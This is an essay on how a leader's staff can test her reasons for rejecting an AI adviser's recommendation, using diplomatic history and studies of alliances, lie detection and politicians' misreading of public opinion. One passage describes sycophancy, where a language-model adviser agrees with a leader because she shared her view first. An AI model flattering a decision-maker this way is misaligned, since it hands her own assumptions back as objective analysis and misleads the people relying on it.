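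These arguments mostly concern threats between rivals. Of them, the argument about reputation applies best to an assurance from an ally, who will need the leader to believe him again next year. Reputation is a weaker guarantee when the assurance comes from a prime minister who expects to lose an election in the spring.

### What the Berlin documents show

Katagiri and Min tested the theories on the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin. They digitised more than 18,000 documents. Telegrams to the State Department recorded what Soviet officials had said in private, and transcripts from an American monitoring service recorded what Soviet sources had said in public. Internal White House papers showed how worried Washington was. The researchers classified some 1,900 short passages by hand, by whether each expressed a Soviet willingness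 to use force, then trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They also used *New York Times* reports to compile a list of 91 hostile acts, most of which involved stopping or holding military convoys.

They then estimated how each kind of signal changed the weekly number of White House documents that expressed alarm. A hostile act eventually raised the number by about 12–15% of its weekly average. A private threat from a senior Soviet official raised it by about 5–8%, and a public one by 2–3%, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. Public statements also varied more in how threatening they were. Katagiri and Min think this is because a public speech has several audiences, whereas a private message can be written for one reader. Kennedy made a similar point in October 1961, when he welcomed a private correspondence with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and wrote that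 their letters could be free of Cold War polemics.

The ranking of private statements above public ones is uncertain. For senior officials, the estimate for public statements is so imprecise that the true value could be as large as the estimate for private ones. The sources may also favour private statements. American diplomats included in their telegrams only what they thought worth reporting, which removed much of the noise, while the monitoring service translated thousands of Soviet broadcasts.

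A bigger limitation for a leader's staff is that Katagiri and Min measured what the White House believed, not whether it was right. Similarly, Trager's study of diplomatic papers from the European great powers before 1914 mainly shows that statesmen drew conclusions from what others told them in private. Evidence that leaders find private statements persuasive is not a reason to believe those statements, and could even be a reason to treat them with more care.

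In September 1962 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, privately assured President Kennedy's brother Robert that Moscow would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. The missiles were already on their way. Dobrynin later wrote that his government had not told him about them, so he could have passed any test of sincerity. The staff therefore need to ask about the motives of the government that sent a message as well as those of the person who delivered it.

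When the motive behind an ally's assurance is in doubt, the leader can ask for something that an insincere ally would be reluctant to give. Her counterpart might let her liaison officers into the port this week, or tell his own defence chiefs to prepare the berths. Either step has a drawback for him and involves people who would notice if he broke his promise. If he agrees, she learns more than she would from a second warm phone call. A refusal is harder to interpret, because an honest ally might also refuse for fear of leaks.

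### Promises the speaker can't keep

In late 1972 Richard Nixon wanted South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, to accept a peace agreement that left North Vietnamese troops in the South. Nixon assured Thieu in private letters that the United States would retaliate if the North broke the agreement, and in January 1973 he promised to respond "with full force".

Thieu could be certain of the wording, because he had it in writing, signed by Nixon. Nixon's motive was more worrying. He wanted Thieu's consent badly enough to warn that he would otherwise sign without him, so he had every reason to promise whatever might get it. Historians still disagree about whether Nixon planned to bomb again or mainly wanted a decent interval between the American departure and a South Vietnamese defeat.

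Whatever Nixon intended, he depended on Congress for the money. In early January 1973 the Democrats, who controlled both houses, voted in party meetings to cut off funds for the war. That summer Congress barred American combat in Indochina after 15 August. Nixon resigned a year later over Watergate. When North Vietnam launched its final offensive in 1975, no American bombers came, and Saigon fell on 30 April. Keeping the letters secret had weakened the promise, since Congress was unlikely to feel bound by a commitment it had never seen.

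Thieu may have understood much of this and signed because he had no better choice, so the case isn't clear evidence that he was gullible. It does show that public information can matter more than a private assurance. Newspapers reported the votes in Congress, so an adviser with no other source would have had a sounder basis for a forecast than a leader who relied on the private letters alone.

Political scientists find the same weakness in published treaties. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) studied commitments between 1816 and 1944 and found that states were more likely to break them when their power or how they made policy had changed since they signed. A week-old promise has had less time to become outdated than a twenty-year-old treaty, but the staff should still list what has to stay the same until the ships arrive, such as the coalition, the defence minister and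 public opinion.

Leeds also found that democracies and minor powers were less likely to break their word. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, disputes the finding about democracies and attributes reliability to the strategic situation and the opportunities to renege. The staff would do better to examine this ally's interests and opportunities to back out than to credit him for holding elections.

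Turkey's case in 2003 involved something close to the kind of promise at issue here. On 1 March its government asked parliament to let American troops attack Iraq from Turkish soil, while ships carrying their equipment waited off the coast. More members voted for the motion than against it, but abstentions left it just short of the required majority, and the troops had to take another route.

Saddam Hussein also misjudged the war. He expected France and Russia to prevent an invasion, according to a 2006 *Foreign Affairs* article by Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who had studied captured Iraqi documents and interviewed captured officials for the US military. Both countries had valuable contracts in Iraq and vetoes in the UN Security Council. The officials had their own reasons to blame Saddam's judgement after his fall, but his public conduct is consistent with their account.

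Saddam was largely right about what France and Russia would do. They opposed the war and made clear that they would block a resolution authorising it. The United States and Britain then gave up on the resolution and invaded on 20 March. Saddam could have learned from NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, which the Security Council had not authorised, that a veto can't stop a military attack. He also had private evidence against his view. In February Vladimir Putin sent Yevgeny Primakov, a former prime minister who had known Saddam for decades, to urge him to step down. Russia would hardly have asked that if it had been confident of protecting him.

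Asking whether a foreign leader could deliver on an assurance requires specifying what he would deliver. An ally's prime minister may be able to get his cabinet to agree to open the bases, but a dockworkers' strike or a court ruling could still keep them closed.

### What secrecy does to the rival

Some promises are private only because the leaders happened to be on the phone, but when a promise has to stay private, the staff should find out why. *The logic of secret alliances* (2025) tries to explain why states form secret alliances, which can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about them. It proposes that making a new alliance public would also reveal where its members' sympathies lie, which they may want to hide. Kuo (2020), in *Secrecy among Friends*, adds that states press their secret partners not to make public pacts later, so each hidden partnership makes the next one harder to announce.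 An ally may therefore refuse to repeat a sincere promise in public because of an agreement with another partner.

A more worrying explanation for the secrecy is that the foreign leader's own public would object to the promise. In that case, secrecy protects him only until he has to act. Weinberger could help Britain quietly for weeks because few people see a fuel transfer on a remote island, but people in a port town would see a foreign fleet in the harbour. If the leader would abandon the promise were it published today, the staff should ask why he would keep it once the fleet arrives.

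A secret promise can also make war more likely. In "Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict" (2016), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used secret alliances to test the idea that wars begin when both sides are too confident. A state with a hidden ally is stronger than its opponent realises, so it demands more than the opponent thinks it has to concede, and bargaining breaks down. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* summarises their conclusion that such optimism is a plausible and significant trigger for conflict. However, states may look for secret allies because they already expect to fight, so a link between secret alliances and war would not by itself show that the alliances cause war.

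If Bas and Schub are right, a leader with an ally's private promise of bases should not expect her rival to become more accommodating, because he is still planning as if the bases were closed to her. Even if she is right about the ally, launching the operation may be a mistake, since a rival who knew about the promise might have backed down without an operation. So she has reason to ask the ally whether he would let the rival find out.

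### How often allies keep published promises

Nobody has a count of how many private assurances governments have kept or broken. The closest available figures are for published treaties, and estimates vary. *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the record to 2003 and found that states had honoured only half of their commitments. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) gives the most recent estimate, about two-thirds.

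| Estimate | Period | Commitments | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Several types of pact | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Several types of pact | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defence pacts | 14% |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | Two centuries | Alliances invoked by war | About two-thirds |

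The later period explains most of the gap between the first two rows. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used the same rule as Leeds and colleagues for deciding whether a state had kept its word. Storm's case counts imply that states honoured 36 of 59 defence commitments (61%) before 1945 and only 6 of 43 (14%) afterwards. The type of promise probably matters too, since a state can keep a non-aggression pact by doing nothing.

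Storm gives good reasons to think the collapse after 1945 overstates how unreliable allies became. An alliance enters the count only if war breaks out, and strong alliances may deter the attacks that would have tested them. Only 19% of the defence alliances active after 1945 faced a test, compared with 53% before. Treaties also became vaguer. Most American ones oblige each party only to "act to meet the common danger" through its own constitutional processes, which need not mean fighting. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds also find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but they attribute the figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

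The rule for keeping a promise is also strict. An ally bound to defend another has to fight; providing arms, bases or political support does not count. On this measure, the United States has not honoured any commitment since 1945. Its failures include the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, although American warships escorted supply convoys towards an island under Chinese bombardment. Two more come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, because the United States had promised to defend both.

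A leader wondering whether an ally will open his bases should therefore be wary of all these percentages. Lending a harbour is easier than going to war, which suggests that allies would do it more often. But a remark on the phone, unlike most treaties, is neither public nor ratified, which suggests that they would do it less often. Past requests for the use of bases or airspace would make a better comparison. In 1986, Britain let American bombers take off from its airfields to attack Libya, while France refused to let them fly over its territory. An AI adviser could compile a list of such requests from public sources in an afternoon, provided the staff ask it to include refusals.

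Even a good list of promises kept and broken is not enough to update a probability on an assurance. For the likelihood ratio, the staff need to estimate how often governments that later open their bases first give a private promise like this one, and how often governments that keep their bases closed give an equally warm promise. If the two rates are close, the phone call should hardly change the forecast, however sincere the caller sounded. The staff should also check whether the adviser's forecast already accounts for the ally's published treaty and its record of keeping it.

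## Testing a leader's judgement of a rival leader

A leader's judgement of a rival is harder to test than a private promise, which has wording that staff can check. The judgement may be no more than "he is bluffing" or "he wants a way out", and no note of the meeting can confirm it. But the leader has met the rival and her AI adviser has not, and she may feel surer of her impression than of any document.

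A government's papers usually show the position its officials settled on, with the doubts removed. A leader who meets her rival in person may see him struggle with a question nobody prepared him for, defer to a general, or look seriously ill. Wong (2016) argues that meetings also let diplomats convey intentions that impersonal channels lose or distort. Other people in the room can confirm ordinary facts, such as that the rival deferred to a general, but they can't confirm what he intends.

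### The case for meeting in person

Many scholars of international relations discount both private assurances and what leaders say in person, because leaders can easily say things they don't mean. Holmes (2013) replies in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* that leaders and diplomats have long insisted that there is often no substitute for meeting in person. According to a workshop summary from the University of Birmingham, leaders have struggled to explain why, beyond saying that they know it by instinct.

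Holmes takes his explanation from neuroscience. In the 1990s, researchers in Italy found cells in monkeys' brains that fire both when the monkey grasps an object and when it watches someone else grasp one. Holmes argues in his 2018 book that people have a similar mirror system, which intuitively simulates the intentions of others, as de Posch (2018) puts it in a review. This would explain why meeting someone in person differs from reading his letters.

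Neuroscientists disagree about how much these cells contribute to understanding other people. Even if Holmes is right about them, the best-known experiments concern immediate actions, such as whether someone reaching for a cup is about to drink from it or clear it away, and a plan to invade next spring involves no comparable gesture. William & Mary's *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy* also lists political objections, including that leaders lie, change their minds and lose power.

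Nicholas Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* (2018) argues instead that a personal bond between two leaders can help them interpret each other's conciliatory moves correctly. Reagan and Gorbachev are his best-known example. He also discusses India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who took a bus to Lahore in February 1999 to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. The two seemed to trust each other, but Pakistani soldiers were already moving into positions on the Indian side of the line near Kargil, and by May the two countries were fighting. Sharif later said that his army chief had not told him about the operation, which the army chief denied. If Sharif was telling the truth, Vajpayee could have judged him correctly and still been wrong about what Pakistan's army would do.

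Rapport may also reveal less about the other person than it seems to. *Social bonding in diplomacy* (2019) proposes that bonds between diplomats depend mainly on how their interaction goes, and less on their dispositions or surroundings. If so, a leader who feels close to her rival after a meeting has learned that the meeting went well, but she might have felt just as close to a more dangerous man if her meeting with him had gone as well.

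### What leaders and analysts pay attention to

Leaders use their personal impressions of a rival, whether or not those impressions are accurate. *The Personal Touch* (Hall and Yarhi-Milo, 2012) argues that leaders treat these impressions as credible evidence of sincerity, alongside the costly actions that most theorists consider informative. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) tests a broader version of this idea using more than 30,000 documents about British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union under Carter and Reagan.

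She found that political leaders gave weight to vivid evidence, such as a rival's tone of voice and mood, and to actions that fitted their own theories of how he behaved. Intelligence services mostly counted weapons, which they had the means and expertise to track, and inferred intentions from the totals. Their reasoning was sometimes circular. American analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project how many weapons Moscow would build, then used the projections as evidence of those intentions.

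Analysts sometimes deferred to a leader because he had met his rival in person. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, recalled that when the president's forecast about Leonid Brezhnev differed from the agency's, he had to allow that Carter might understand Brezhnev better, having met him. The two leaders met in Vienna in June 1979 to sign an arms control treaty. Six months later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Carter was shocked and felt that Brezhnev had deceived him. Nothing in the record shows that Carter's judgement of Brezhnev deserved Turner's deference.

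### What experiments say about reading people

In "Accuracy of Deception Judgments" (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined 206 papers in which 24,483 people without training or special equipment judged whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

Seeming honest is only weak evidence that someone is telling the truth. People in the experiments believed 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies, so "he seemed honest to me" has a likelihood ratio of 0.61 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.15. If a leader thought there was a 50% chance that her rival was telling the truth, his seeming honest should raise that to about 54%.

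Bond and DePaulo also found that police officers and others who deal with liars professionally were no better than anyone else at detecting lies. People who only heard the speaker did about as well as those who could also see him, which counts against the claim that a meeting reveals much more than a phone call. Their second analysis, published in 2008, found that people barely differ in their ability to detect lies, and that the best scores were no higher than chance would produce. People differ much more in how believable they are, whether or not they are lying. Someone who has risen to lead a country is probably more believable than most.

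Lie detection is only part of judging a person, so research on interviews is also relevant. For "Belief in the Unstructured Interview" (2013), Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanael Peterson asked students to predict the grades that two fellow students would get that semester. The predictors had background information about both, including their earlier grades, and interviewed one of them, asking whatever they liked. Their predictions were less accurate for the students they interviewed, with a correlation between predicted and actual grades of about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for the students they didn't interview.

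In some of the interviews, the person answering secretly followed a rule that made the answers random. None of the interviewers noticed. They made a coherent character out of the random answers and felt they had got to know the person about as well as interviewers who received honest answers did. Dana and colleagues also found that people would rather have an interview they knew to be random than no interview at all.

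A foreign leader's record is the equivalent of a student's earlier grades. It includes what he has done in previous crises and which agreements he has kept. The prime minister may learn nothing from meeting him, but the greater danger is that a vivid impression of him will make her neglect this record.

### Do these experiments apply to heads of government?

A prime minister could fairly object that her task differs from that of a student who watches a stranger on video and decides whether one sentence is true. She may have met her rival six times over four years, and she can ask him questions. She is trying to judge his plans, and both of them know that a mistake could start a war.

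The high stakes probably help her less than she expects. Bond and DePaulo found that people strongly motivated to be believed look more deceptive, even when they are telling the truth. A nervous rival may be lying, or he may be desperate for her to believe something true.

Getting to know a rival leader also has mixed effects. In a 1986 study of dating couples, Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks found that as partners grew closer, they became more confident about judging each other and more inclined to presume honesty, which made them worse at catching lies. Relations between rival leaders differ from those between couples, but a leader who has begun to call her counterpart a friend should expect some of the same bias.

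One clear advantage of repeated meetings is that she can compare what the rival told her in March with what he did in June. Most people catch lies roughly this way. When Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had discovered a lie, most described learning the truth later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession. Very few had noticed anything in the liar's manner at the time.

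Nobody has tested whether leaders can judge a rival's intentions over several years, so the experiments can't show that they lack this ability, but nobody has shown that they have it either. The objection is strongest when a leader can list occasions when the rival's private account of his plans proved accurate, and weakest when she has only spent a lot of time with him.

### Chamberlain and Hitler

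Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, flew to Germany three times in September 1938 to negotiate over the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia that Hitler was threatening to seize. After the first meeting, in a letter to his sister quoted by Yarhi-Milo, he wrote that he thought he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but still took him for "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Chamberlain told ministers that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler, and he believed Hitler's assurance that he did not want the rest of Czechoslovakia.

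Chamberlain was right about Hitler's ruthlessness but wrong to trust his word. Some Cabinet colleagues gave more weight to the promises Hitler had already broken. On 22 September, three days after the date on the letter, Chamberlain returned to Germany with Czechoslovak consent to the terms discussed at the first meeting, and Hitler told him that those terms were no longer enough. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, then turned against Hitler's demands, complaining that Hitler had given nothing and was dictating terms as if he had won a war. Chamberlain still signed the Munich agreement, which gave Germany the Sudetenland, and in March 1939 German troops occupied Prague.

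Chamberlain's misjudgement of Hitler doesn't show that he should have relied on his military analysts. The Chiefs of Staff judged German intentions mainly from arms production, and during the crisis they too thought that Germany was not seeking all of Czechoslovakia. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

Sir Robert Vansittart, a senior Foreign Office official, did much better. By mid-1934 he had concluded that Hitler was determined to overturn the settlement in eastern Europe, and soon. His evidence was Hitler's writings and speeches, German broadcasts and teaching, and Germany's past actions. Nearly all of this was public, so an AI adviser could have read it too. However, Vansittart had been hawkish about Germany from the start, and someone who always expects the worst will sometimes be right. He also explained his success by saying that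 he knew the Germans better than the military did, which is hard to test.

### Reagan, Shultz and Gorbachev

Ronald Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits between 1985 and 1988 and came to regard him as almost a friend. His secretary of state, George Shultz, formed a similar relationship with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. By the middle of 1988, both Americans believed that Soviet aims had fundamentally changed.

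The intelligence agencies disagreed. In joint estimates throughout 1987 and 1988, they described Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics to relieve economic pressure and weaken support for Western rearmament, and traditional Soviet goals as unchanged. They did not revise this view until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November, they still warned in an estimate of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. The CIA had also failed to foresee the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan or the large cut in conventional forces that Gorbachev announced in December 1988.

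Events mostly supported Reagan and Shultz's judgement. Soviet troops left Afghanistan, and Gorbachev let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall without sending in the army. But Yarhi-Milo deliberately leaves open who judged Soviet intentions correctly, because settling that would require knowing what Soviet leaders intended. The analysts were right that Gorbachev needed relief from the cost of the arms race, and he was trying to save Soviet communism. But they wrongly assumed that a leader with those motives would do nothing drastic.

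Reagan's success is also weaker evidence for personal impressions than it first appears. After the first summit, he still said that Gorbachev was committed to traditional Soviet goals. He changed his mind gradually during 1987 and 1988, as Gorbachev accepted a treaty that required the Soviet Union to give up more missiles than the United States and then began to withdraw from Afghanistan. Reagan also privately gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and some of them began to receive exit permits. Liking Gorbachev may have made Reagan quicker to notice what these actions meant, but he also had the actions themselves as evidence.

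The contrast with Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, is poor evidence that the meetings taught Reagan something. Weinberger saw the same actions, had much less contact with the Soviet leaders and never changed his mind. But he also started with more hawkish views and considered Gorbachev's commitment to communism decisive.

Chamberlain, by contrast, had little except words. An observer in September 1938 could have noticed this without knowing how the story ended.

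These two cases can't show how often leaders judge their rivals correctly. People remember them because one preceded a world war and the other the end of the Cold War. If Hitler had died that winter and his successor had stopped at the Sudetenland, Chamberlain might have a reputation as a shrewd judge of character. A fair count would include every occasion on which a leader recorded an impression of a rival, most of them forgotten because nothing much followed, but nobody has made one. Halifax's visit to Germany in November 1937 is a less famous example. After three hours with Hitler, he reported that the Germans had "no policy of immediate adventure", four months before they annexed Austria.

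### The adviser's own view of the rival

An AI adviser may already have a view of the rival from his speeches, his record and the memoirs of people who have negotiated with him. If a leader reports that he is stubborn and hates losing face, she may only be repeating what former ministers have already published. Her staff should ask the adviser to describe the rival before she shares her impression. Otherwise the adviser may agree with her because of a tendency in language models known as sycophancy. In TIME's *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), Yarhi-Milo warns that AI could return leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis".

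Some governments have gone further and built simulated leaders. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a CIA tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The chatbot helps with the agency's long-standing work of profiling leaders from published and secret material. The CIA's chief technology officer praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had built it. The report includes no figures on whether the virtual leaders' answers match what the real ones later do.

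There seem to be no public tests of how well language models predict a particular head of government, so the nearest evidence comes from tests on other people and from games. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) built digital twins of company finance chiefs, models meant to answer survey questions as each person would. The twins' answers significantly predicted the real executives' answers, and they did best when the model had that executive's earlier survey answers. This is encouraging, but a rival leader does not give regular, candid survey answers, and his public statements are partly meant to mislead.

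*Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) gave language models access to tweets from the official accounts of individual members of Congress, and argues that the result goes beyond generic human-like text. This is useful evidence that a model can capture how a politician presents himself. But how a foreign leader presents himself in public may be a poor guide to what he will do when his generals bring him a plan. A chatbot that sounds exactly like him could make analysts overconfident, just as a good meeting with him can.

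Simulated crises come closer to the decisions that matter. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models' choices in such crises with those of human players. The models played five governments, choosing economic, security and diplomatic actions for each from a fixed list. The human players were not the leaders of the governments they represented, so agreement between them and the models is weak evidence of what those leaders would do.

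*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models play against each other in nuclear crises and predict their opponent's next move. It scored moves on an escalation ladder, where nuclear posturing counts as 175 points and a strategic nuclear threat as 850. Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to predict less aggression than its opponents showed. The models often predicted well because they took account of their opponents' past behaviour, but some predictions were badly wrong at the most dangerous moments. The average errors can obscure these failures, since most turns in a crisis are routine. The opponents were also language models, and real leaders could be harder or easier to predict.

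None of this proves that the adviser's view of the rival is better than the leader's. The adviser's view does have a practical advantage, because the staff can ask for it in writing, with probabilities.

### Turning an impression into predictions

The leader's view should also be stated as a prediction that can be tested. Suppose a prime minister returns from a summit convinced that her rival wants a way out of a border standoff, while the adviser thinks he is playing for time until reinforcements arrive. "He wants a way out" is too vague to be proved wrong. Her staff should ask her to name something he will do in the next few weeks if she is right, but would be unlikely to do if the adviser is right.

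The leader might predict that her rival will pull his artillery back behind the river by 20 June. She gives this a 70% chance, and the AI adviser, which has not heard her prediction, gives it 20%. The prediction is useful because their estimates are far apart. A prediction that he will make a conciliatory speech would be useless if both thought it 80% likely, since he would make one whether he wanted peace or just more time.

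The best predictions concern actions that the rival controls, that would harm his interests if he were insincere, and that people outside the leader's office can observe. The leader must also be able to check them before she has to decide. Chamberlain's trust in Hitler implied that Hitler would accept the terms they had discussed once the Czechoslovaks agreed to them. If Chamberlain had written down that prediction on 19 September, he would have seen it fail on the 22nd, a week before Munich, when Hitler rejected those terms.

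The result of one prediction can't show whether the prime minister judges a rival leader well. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who sees a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses it. He may have judged badly or been unlucky, and the usual way to find out is to assess many such judgements together. The prime minister should therefore make several predictions, preferably about several leaders, because five predictions about one man in one month may all succeed or fail for the same reason. Scoring them properly takes longer than most crises last, so she needs to start well before the crisis in which she wants to rely on her judgement.

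If the leader has to decide tomorrow, her staff can search the notes of earlier summits for what she said at the time about the people she met, and check what those people went on to do. They should include the impressions she has forgotten as well as the ones she likes to retell. Without such a record, they should give her new impression of the rival little weight.

If a leader can't name anything her rival will do differently from what the adviser expects, her impression of him gives her no reason to override the recommendation. It may still help her decide how to talk to him.

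## Testing a claim about domestic political limits

A leader has spent decades among her own voters and colleagues, so she has a better claim to know what they will accept than what a foreign rival will, whom she may have met half a dozen times. When she rejects her AI adviser's recommendation because "my country will not stand for this", her staff should find out what she means before taking her word for it. If she means that voters will turn against the policy, a poll can test the claim. If she means that a coalition partner or rebels in her own party will block it, her whips can count the votes. She may also mean that the policy is possible but would endanger something she cares about more, such as a health bill or the next election. That is a goal rather than a fact, and she should present it to the adviser as a goal.

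Leaders tend to confuse what is politically impossible with what is politically difficult. Suppose a prime minister says that her party will never accept a ceasefire. A poll then finds that most of its voters would, and her chief whip finds nine likely rebels. She could lose twenty and still win the vote. Her remaining objection is that she does not want a row with nine colleagues a year before an election. She may be right to avoid the row, but the adviser should treat it as a drawback of a ceasefire that is still possible.

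### How well politicians know what voters want

Elected politicians are bad at judging public opinion. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) used surveys from 2012 and 2014, covering nine issues in all, in which 3,765 American state politicians estimated their constituents' opinions. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error. According to Good Authority, a political science blog that described an early version of the research, conservative politicians overestimated their constituents' conservatism by over 20 percentage points, while liberal politicians typically erred in the same direction by several points. A follow-up survey found no sign that campaigns or elections had corrected the mistakes. One likely cause is that Republican citizens contacted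 their legislators more often than other people did.

European and Canadian politicians are no better at estimating public opinion. For *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues (2023) asked 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland what percentage of the public supported various policies, and compared more than 10,000 of their estimates with actual levels of support. The errors were large, and the politicians were regularly wrong about which side had the majority. They were hardly more accurate than ordinary citizens, and they also misjudged their own party's voters.

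Researchers agree less about the direction of the error. Most politicians in those four countries also overestimated how conservative the public was. But research discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* gives less support to a general conservative bias. It found that unelected elites tend to assume the public shares their views, whatever those views are. If a leader dislikes a treaty and says voters would never accept it, her staff should consider whether she is describing her own opinion.

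There is less evidence on foreign policy, and it is older. In the 1990s many American policymakers believed that the public wanted to withdraw from world affairs. In *Misreading the Public*, Kull and Destler (1999) compared that belief with opinion polls and found that people wanted to share responsibility with other nations, particularly through the United Nations. Maynes, reviewing the book, noted that both parties had made the mistake. Duck of Minerva's *Why do opinion leaders misjudge public attitudes* (2019) describes a 2016 survey in which American opinion leaders misjudged what the public thought about deporting migrants. Polls were much easier to find by then, but leaders may not have been consulting them.

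Giving politicians better data may not help much either. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to look at figures on their own constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked, and they were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards.

Politicians did better on civil rights in an older study. Warren Miller and Donald Stokes reported in 1963 that members of Congress had a good idea of where their districts stood on that issue, but a poor idea of where they stood on American involvement abroad. Voters felt strongly about civil rights and raised it with their representatives, which is not true of most foreign policy. Miller and Stokes also measured whether members knew how their district compared with others, and a politician can know that while overestimating support for a policy in every district.

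A prime minister could object that most of these politicians were legislators judging domestic issues, whereas she employs her own pollsters. A private poll may well be useful private knowledge, and her staff can give it to the adviser. But if she has only a feeling about the public mood, these studies offer no reason to prefer it to the adviser's reading of published polls.

### What a poll can settle

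A poll can mislead if it asks about a simpler policy than the one the leader will carry out. Most Americans told pollsters they wanted to leave Afghanistan. But in *The Insiders' Game* (2024), a Brookings panel discussion, Edward Luce of the Financial Times pointed out that more people approved than disapproved of President Biden until the withdrawal of August 2021, and that more had disapproved ever since. Luce asked whether voters had objected to weakness or to the incompetence of the exit. Rising prices and the pandemic probably hurt Biden too. Still, Biden could not have learned from a poll on whether to leave how people would react to scenes of chaos at Kabul airport.

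Opinion on a war also depends on what other politicians say about it. In *The Insiders' Game*, the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders (2024) summarises research on American wars. This research found that the public generally supports the government when leading politicians are united, but that voters mostly follow their own party when those politicians are divided. A poll taken before the opposition states its position may therefore be out of date within a week, so the staff should find out what the main politicians intend to say before relying on it. Saunders also notes that foreign policy rarely matters much to voters, and that the killing of Osama bin Laden raised Barack Obama's approval rating for only a few weeks.

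### Bargains among politicians

Saunders argues that leaders deciding on war answer mainly to elites, meaning legislators, military commanders and senior officials. These people can block a bill, obstruct a policy from within or tell the press that it is failing. A leader can win them over with what she calls side payments, such as a change in military strategy or a concession on an unrelated law. The leader can also decide who gets what information. In the Brookings discussion, Saunders observed that elites, unlike voters, have proper names, and that a president can call them into the Oval Office.

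Private knowledge is much more plausible here than in claims about the public, because the leader negotiated the political bargains herself and no dataset records them. Suppose her finance minister has agreed not to oppose an operation in return for a promise about next year's budget. The adviser has only his record of opposing every similar operation for ten years, so it predicts that he will resign. She knows he has said he won't, though he may not keep his word.

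The leader's claim still needs checking, because politicians at home have the same incentive to bluff as foreign governments do. A backbencher who threatens to vote against a war unless her constituency keeps its barracks may intend to vote for the war anyway. The staff can ask the chief whip whether he has heard the same threat and what would change her mind.

Even professional vote-counters make mistakes. In August 2013 the House of Commons unexpectedly rejected David Cameron's plan for military action against Syria, by 285 votes to 272. Seven members switching sides would have reversed the result. In a vote that close, a leader who would say "I have the numbers" should instead give the adviser a probability.

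A count can also become outdated because of what the leader told people to win them over. Saunders argues that leaders manage information partly to influence other elites' views of a war's chances of success. If a prime minister told her cabinet that an operation had a 70% chance of success, and the adviser now estimates 40%, she can't assume that the ministers who agreed at 70% still support it.

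Domestic limits can also push a leader towards war. According to Saunders, a dovish president who wants to stay out of a conflict may have to put so much effort into placating hawks that he has little left for his domestic programme. Fighting a small war can look easier, but he may then become trapped in it. A leader's claim that domestic politics forces him to enter a war therefore deserves as much scrutiny as a claim that his party won't let him. However, Saunders's book is mainly about American presidents and doesn't measure how often they correctly predict what other politicians will do.

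### Johnson and Vietnam in July 1965

On 28 July 1965, Lyndon Johnson announced that he was raising American forces in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000 and would send more later. He had rejected the advice of George Ball, a senior State Department official, to cut American losses. He had also rejected a proposal from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to call up the reserves, which would have made it obvious that the country was entering a major war. Johnson feared that either course would wreck the Great Society, his programme of reforms in civil rights, health and education.

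Francis Bator (2007), in *No Good Choices*, argues that the limit was real. He writes that Johnson knew how to count votes and believed that backing away in Vietnam that year would mean no Great Society. Bator had served on Johnson's national security staff, so he knew the president well but was hardly a neutral judge of him. Saunders (2015), in *War and the Inner Circle*, points out that Johnson had just won a landslide and that the public knew little about Vietnam, and concludes that his main domestic task was managing elites. Few presidents have been better at that, so Johnson's private judgement of Congress probably had as strong a claim to deference as any leader's.

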